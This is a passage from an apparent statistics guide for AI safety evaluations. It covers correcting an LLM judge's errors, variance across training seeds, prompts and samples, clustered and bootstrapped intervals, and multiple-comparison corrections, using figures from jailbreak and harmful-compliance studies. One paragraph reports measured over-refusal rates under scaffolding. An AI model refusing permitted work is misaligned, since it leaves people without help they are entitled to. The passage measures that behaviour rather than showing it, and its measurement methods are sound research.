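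[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

With 400 judged replies and a calibration sample of 100 compliant and 100 safe replies, the corrected estimate of 20% has a standard error of 4.9 points. The raw estimate of 30% is 10 points too high but looks twice as precise, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Most of the uncertainty from calibration comes from estimating specificity, so using 165 safe and 35 compliant replies would reduce the standard error to 4.5 points with the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find a good split.

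### When the judge errs differently in the two conditions

The correction can make a comparison worse if it uses the same pair of error rates for two models when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose A and B both comply with 20% of requests, but B writes longer refusals, and the judge's specificity is 0.85 for A and 0.80 for B. The measured compliance rates are 30% for A and 34% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20.0% and 25.3%, so the false effect grows from 4 percentage points to 5.3.

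*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias grows in proportion to 1/J. In one test, two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a knowledge benchmark. On the biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. Correcting both models' biology scores with shared error rates produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference between the two values. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe, since a small calibration sample will often give one.

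Lee and colleagues' result is compatible with Fiedler's, though they appear more optimistic. They show that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test replies differ, including in the share that are compliant, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly compliant. Fiedler studies what happens when that assumption fails.

The safest design is to label a random sample of replies from each condition and correct each condition's rate with its own error rates, though estimating those error rates adds noise. If people label 200 replies per condition, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 in both, and the observed rates are 12% and 18%, uncertainty in the error rates alone contributes a standard error of about 2.2 points to the difference. Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the human-labelled rate and adds the difference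 between the judge's rate on all replies and its rate on the labelled sample. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals stayed close to their intended 95% coverage even when J was low.

### Judge errors in three safety studies

The largest correction is in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, where a human audit lowered the mean non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. The judge identified 97.7% of the replies that people counted as non-refusals, but only 52.8% of its non-refusal labels were correct (its precision). Chang and colleagues multiplied the judge's rates by its precision, estimated separately for each of two prompt sources. The audit figures imply a specificity of about 0.63, which gives a rate of about 0.26 under the Rogan–Gladen formula, so the two methods roughly agree on the average.

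They would give different results for differences between models. Precision depends on how common non-refusals are, so a single value cannot suit both a safe model and an unsafe one. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for every model, multiplying by 0.528 would shrink a true 10-point difference to about 3 points. Chang and colleagues also tested whether precision varied with the pretraining data and detected no dependence (p = 0.32). But the audit covered about 16 replies per data recipe, and they write that this "is not evidence that the judge errs alike across data recipes".

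Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1%. Most replies were refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, calculated from how often each judge used each label, is 71.2%, so kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62. Although this is fairly high, there was still a large difference in the measured compliance rate, which was 5.6% with one judge and 8.3% with the other. The disagreements were also lopsided. The second judge labelled 940 replies as compliance that the first labelled as refusal, and the reverse happened for 6 replies.

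Larsen also found that a judge can label one model's replies less consistently than another's. When all five greedy replies to a request were identical, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

In Gringras's scaffolding study, using a keyword classifier instead of the language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. What Gringras calls "DeepSeek boundary softening" was a 14.2-point drop under the classifier but a 3.6-point rise under the judge. The apparent rate of information leakage between steps was 39.3% under the classifier and 4.4% under the judge. Only the reduction in over-refusal under map-reduce was stable, at 15.3 points under the classifier and 13.7 under the judge. Gringras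 attributes the problem to long, scaffolded replies, which keyword rules misclassify as partial compliance. Scaffolding therefore changes the classifier's error rate, so a correction shared across conditions fails.

Human labels are imperfect too. In the Bengali safety benchmark by Islam and colleagues, agreement was higher between the judge and the main annotator (kappa 0.67) than between the two annotators (kappa 0.59). In Chang and colleagues' audit, the two annotators disagreed 28 times over whether a reply was a refusal or harmless compliance, and the same annotator chose refusal in 27 of those cases. A corrected rate therefore still depends on how the labelling guide defines each label, so the team should publish the guide and the level of agreement measured before the annotators discussed their labels.

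### How seeds, prompts and samples add up

Suppose a recipe has S checkpoints, each trained with its own seed, and each checkpoint answers the same I prompts K times. Some checkpoints comply more than others, some prompts draw more compliance than others, and repeated replies to one prompt vary at random. If these three sources of variation are independent and simply add up, the variance of the recipe's mean compliance rate is

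seed variance / S + prompt variance / I + sampling variance / (S × I × K)

An unusual checkpoint affects all its I × K replies, so only more checkpoints can average it out. Likewise, an unusually provocative prompt affects every checkpoint, so only more prompts can average it out. Sampling noise is independent in each reply, so it shrinks as the total number of replies grows. The formula leaves out cases where one checkpoint is weak on particular prompts, which Chang and colleagues showed are common across pretraining runs. The variance they add would shrink as S × I grows, so with hundreds of prompts these cases matter much less for the average than for any single prompt.

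A comparison of two recipes on the same prompts has a different prompt term. A request that nearly every model answers raises both rates and cancels when the team subtracts them. What remains is variation in the effect itself, since deleting refusals from the training data may change compliance a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. With equal seed and sampling variances in the two recipes, the variance of the difference is

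2 × seed variance / S + effect variance / I + 2 × sampling variance / (S × I × K)

For A and B, suppose the standard deviations are 3 points between training seeds, 25 points between prompts, 10 points for the effect between prompts, and 25 points for sampling. The seed value is somewhat larger than the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues measured for post-training. Using the same 400 prompts for A and B reduces the prompt variance term from 2 × 625 / 400, or 3.1, to 100 / 400, or 0.25. With one checkpoint per recipe, the seed variance term is 2 × 9, or 18, which is much larger than either prompt term.

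| Checkpoints per recipe | Prompts | Replies per prompt | Total replies | Seed part of the error | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 800 | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 8,000 | 4.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 4.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 2,400 | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |

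With one checkpoint per recipe, using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points, and even unlimited prompts would leave it at 4.2 points. Using three checkpoints per recipe reduces the part of the standard error due to seed variation to 2.4 points, with less than a third as many replies as the larger single-checkpoint designs.

A few checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the seed variance, so the interval has to extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side. The t distribution gives 2.78 standard errors for three checkpoints per recipe and 2.31 for five. An effect of 6 points would then have a typical 95% interval of about −1.5 to 13.5 with three checkpoints and 1.1 to 10.9 with five, so only the interval with five would exclude zero.

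If the claim covers only the two existing checkpoints, the seed term drops out and the standard error, with one reply to each of 400 prompts, is 1.8 points. The report should therefore state whether its error bar applies to two sets of weights or two training recipes.

### Why replies are not independent observations

Suppose the team draws ten replies to each of the 400 prompts from one checkpoint and treats the 4,000 labels as independent. With the values above, the standard error of the compliance rate comes out at 0.6 points. The correct figure for that checkpoint is 1.3 points, because ten replies to one prompt provide much less information about other prompts than single replies to ten prompts would. The variance is larger than the naive one by a factor of

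1 + (K − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Here ρ is 0.5 and K is 10, so the factor is 5.5 and the interval should be about 2.3 times as wide.

The standard error can be much further off in comparisons between recipes. Treating all 8,000 replies from two checkpoints as independent gives the difference a standard error of 0.8 points, but the correct figure for a claim about the recipes is 4.3 points. For a claim about only the two checkpoints, 0.8 points happens to be nearly right, because ignoring the shared prompts inflates the standard error about as much as ignoring the repeated replies shrinks it. These two mistakes may not cancel in another study.

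Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the main guidance on this subject, advises researchers to report a standard error beside every score and to use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as questions about the same passage of text. On real evaluations of Anthropic models, clustered errors were sometimes more than three times as large as naive ones, which treat every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Errors that far off would give a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate an actual rate of roughly 24% to 43%.

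The right cluster depends on how the researchers built the prompt set. Islam and colleagues wrote each harmful act in five versions that differed in language and style, so they grouped results by act. The study of disposition drift likewise groups all paraphrases of a question. For A and B, each request is its own cluster, unless some of the 400 requests are rewordings of each other.

### Bootstrapping whole clusters

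A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one. To build an interval for the two existing checkpoints, the team would draw 400 requests at random with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. For each request drawn, it would take every reply from both checkpoints. It would then recalculate the difference, repeat the process several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual replies instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

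Gringras resampled whole test cases 2,000 times in this way, keeping together all the answers that six models gave to a case under four configurations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, also resamples whole clusters. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where a formula gives the same result, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimates.

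Correcting for a judge's errors is complicated enough to justify a bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 hand-labelled pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 reviewed papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The interval reflects uncertainty from both the choice of papers and the judge's error rates, but it assumes that those rates are constant over all 65,704 pairs. A safety team could do the same by resampling requests instead of papers and using separate error rates for A and B.

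For a claim about recipes, the resampling has to include checkpoints as well as requests. This works poorly with three checkpoints per recipe, because drawing three with replacement understates the variance between them by a third on average, which makes the seed part of the standard error about 18% too small. With so few checkpoints, a t interval based on one average per checkpoint is simpler and more reliable.

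An interval covers only the sources of variation that the researchers resampled. Chang and colleagues' interval for the corrected non-refusal rate, 0.230 to 0.324, describes how the result might change with a different set of audited replies. Their main result is the extra correlation between models from one pretraining run, which they estimate at 0.168 after correction. They give separate intervals of 0.162 to 0.174 over data recipes, 0.161 to 0.175 over prompts and 0.144 to 0.174 over audited replies. They do not combine these intervals, so none of the three covers the total uncertainty.

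### The dispute over small samples

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, this approximation produces intervals that miss the true value too often. In its simulations of paired comparisons with few items, every non-Bayesian method fell well short of its intended coverage. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the two models' results.

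Safety studies often measure rare behaviour, for which the normal approximation can give a misleading interval even with several hundred prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts, and the normal approximation gives nearly the same result, 42.0% to 58.0%. But if a model complies with none of 50 requests, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 0% to 0%, while an exact binomial interval extends to 7.1%.

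Bayesian intervals need a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. With a uniform prior on the compliance rate, 0 compliances in 10 replies gives a posterior mean of 8%. The prior matters most in small studies, which the method is meant to help, so the team should register the prior. The exact McNemar test in the specimen plan already avoids the normal approximation for comparisons of two fixed checkpoints.

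### Testing many cells at once

Researchers usually correct for the many comparisons in a grid with either Holm's method, which limits the chance of making even one false claim, or the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of claims that are false.

Suppose the five cells in the grid for A and B give the p-values below. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/5, finds the largest that passes, and counts it and every smaller one as significant.

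| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

Holm's method suits a study in which a single false positive would have serious consequences, for example if a company will reject a product based on one cell. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for settings worth testing again. The correction has to count every comparison the team ran, so *evalci* applies either method to all pairs of models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

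A single registered primary measure needs no correction for multiple comparisons, which is one reason to name it in advance. The other cells can then be reported as secondary results, with their estimates and intervals. Neither registering one measure nor correcting for several fixes p-values that are already too small, such as those that ignore variation across seeds when the claim is about training recipes.
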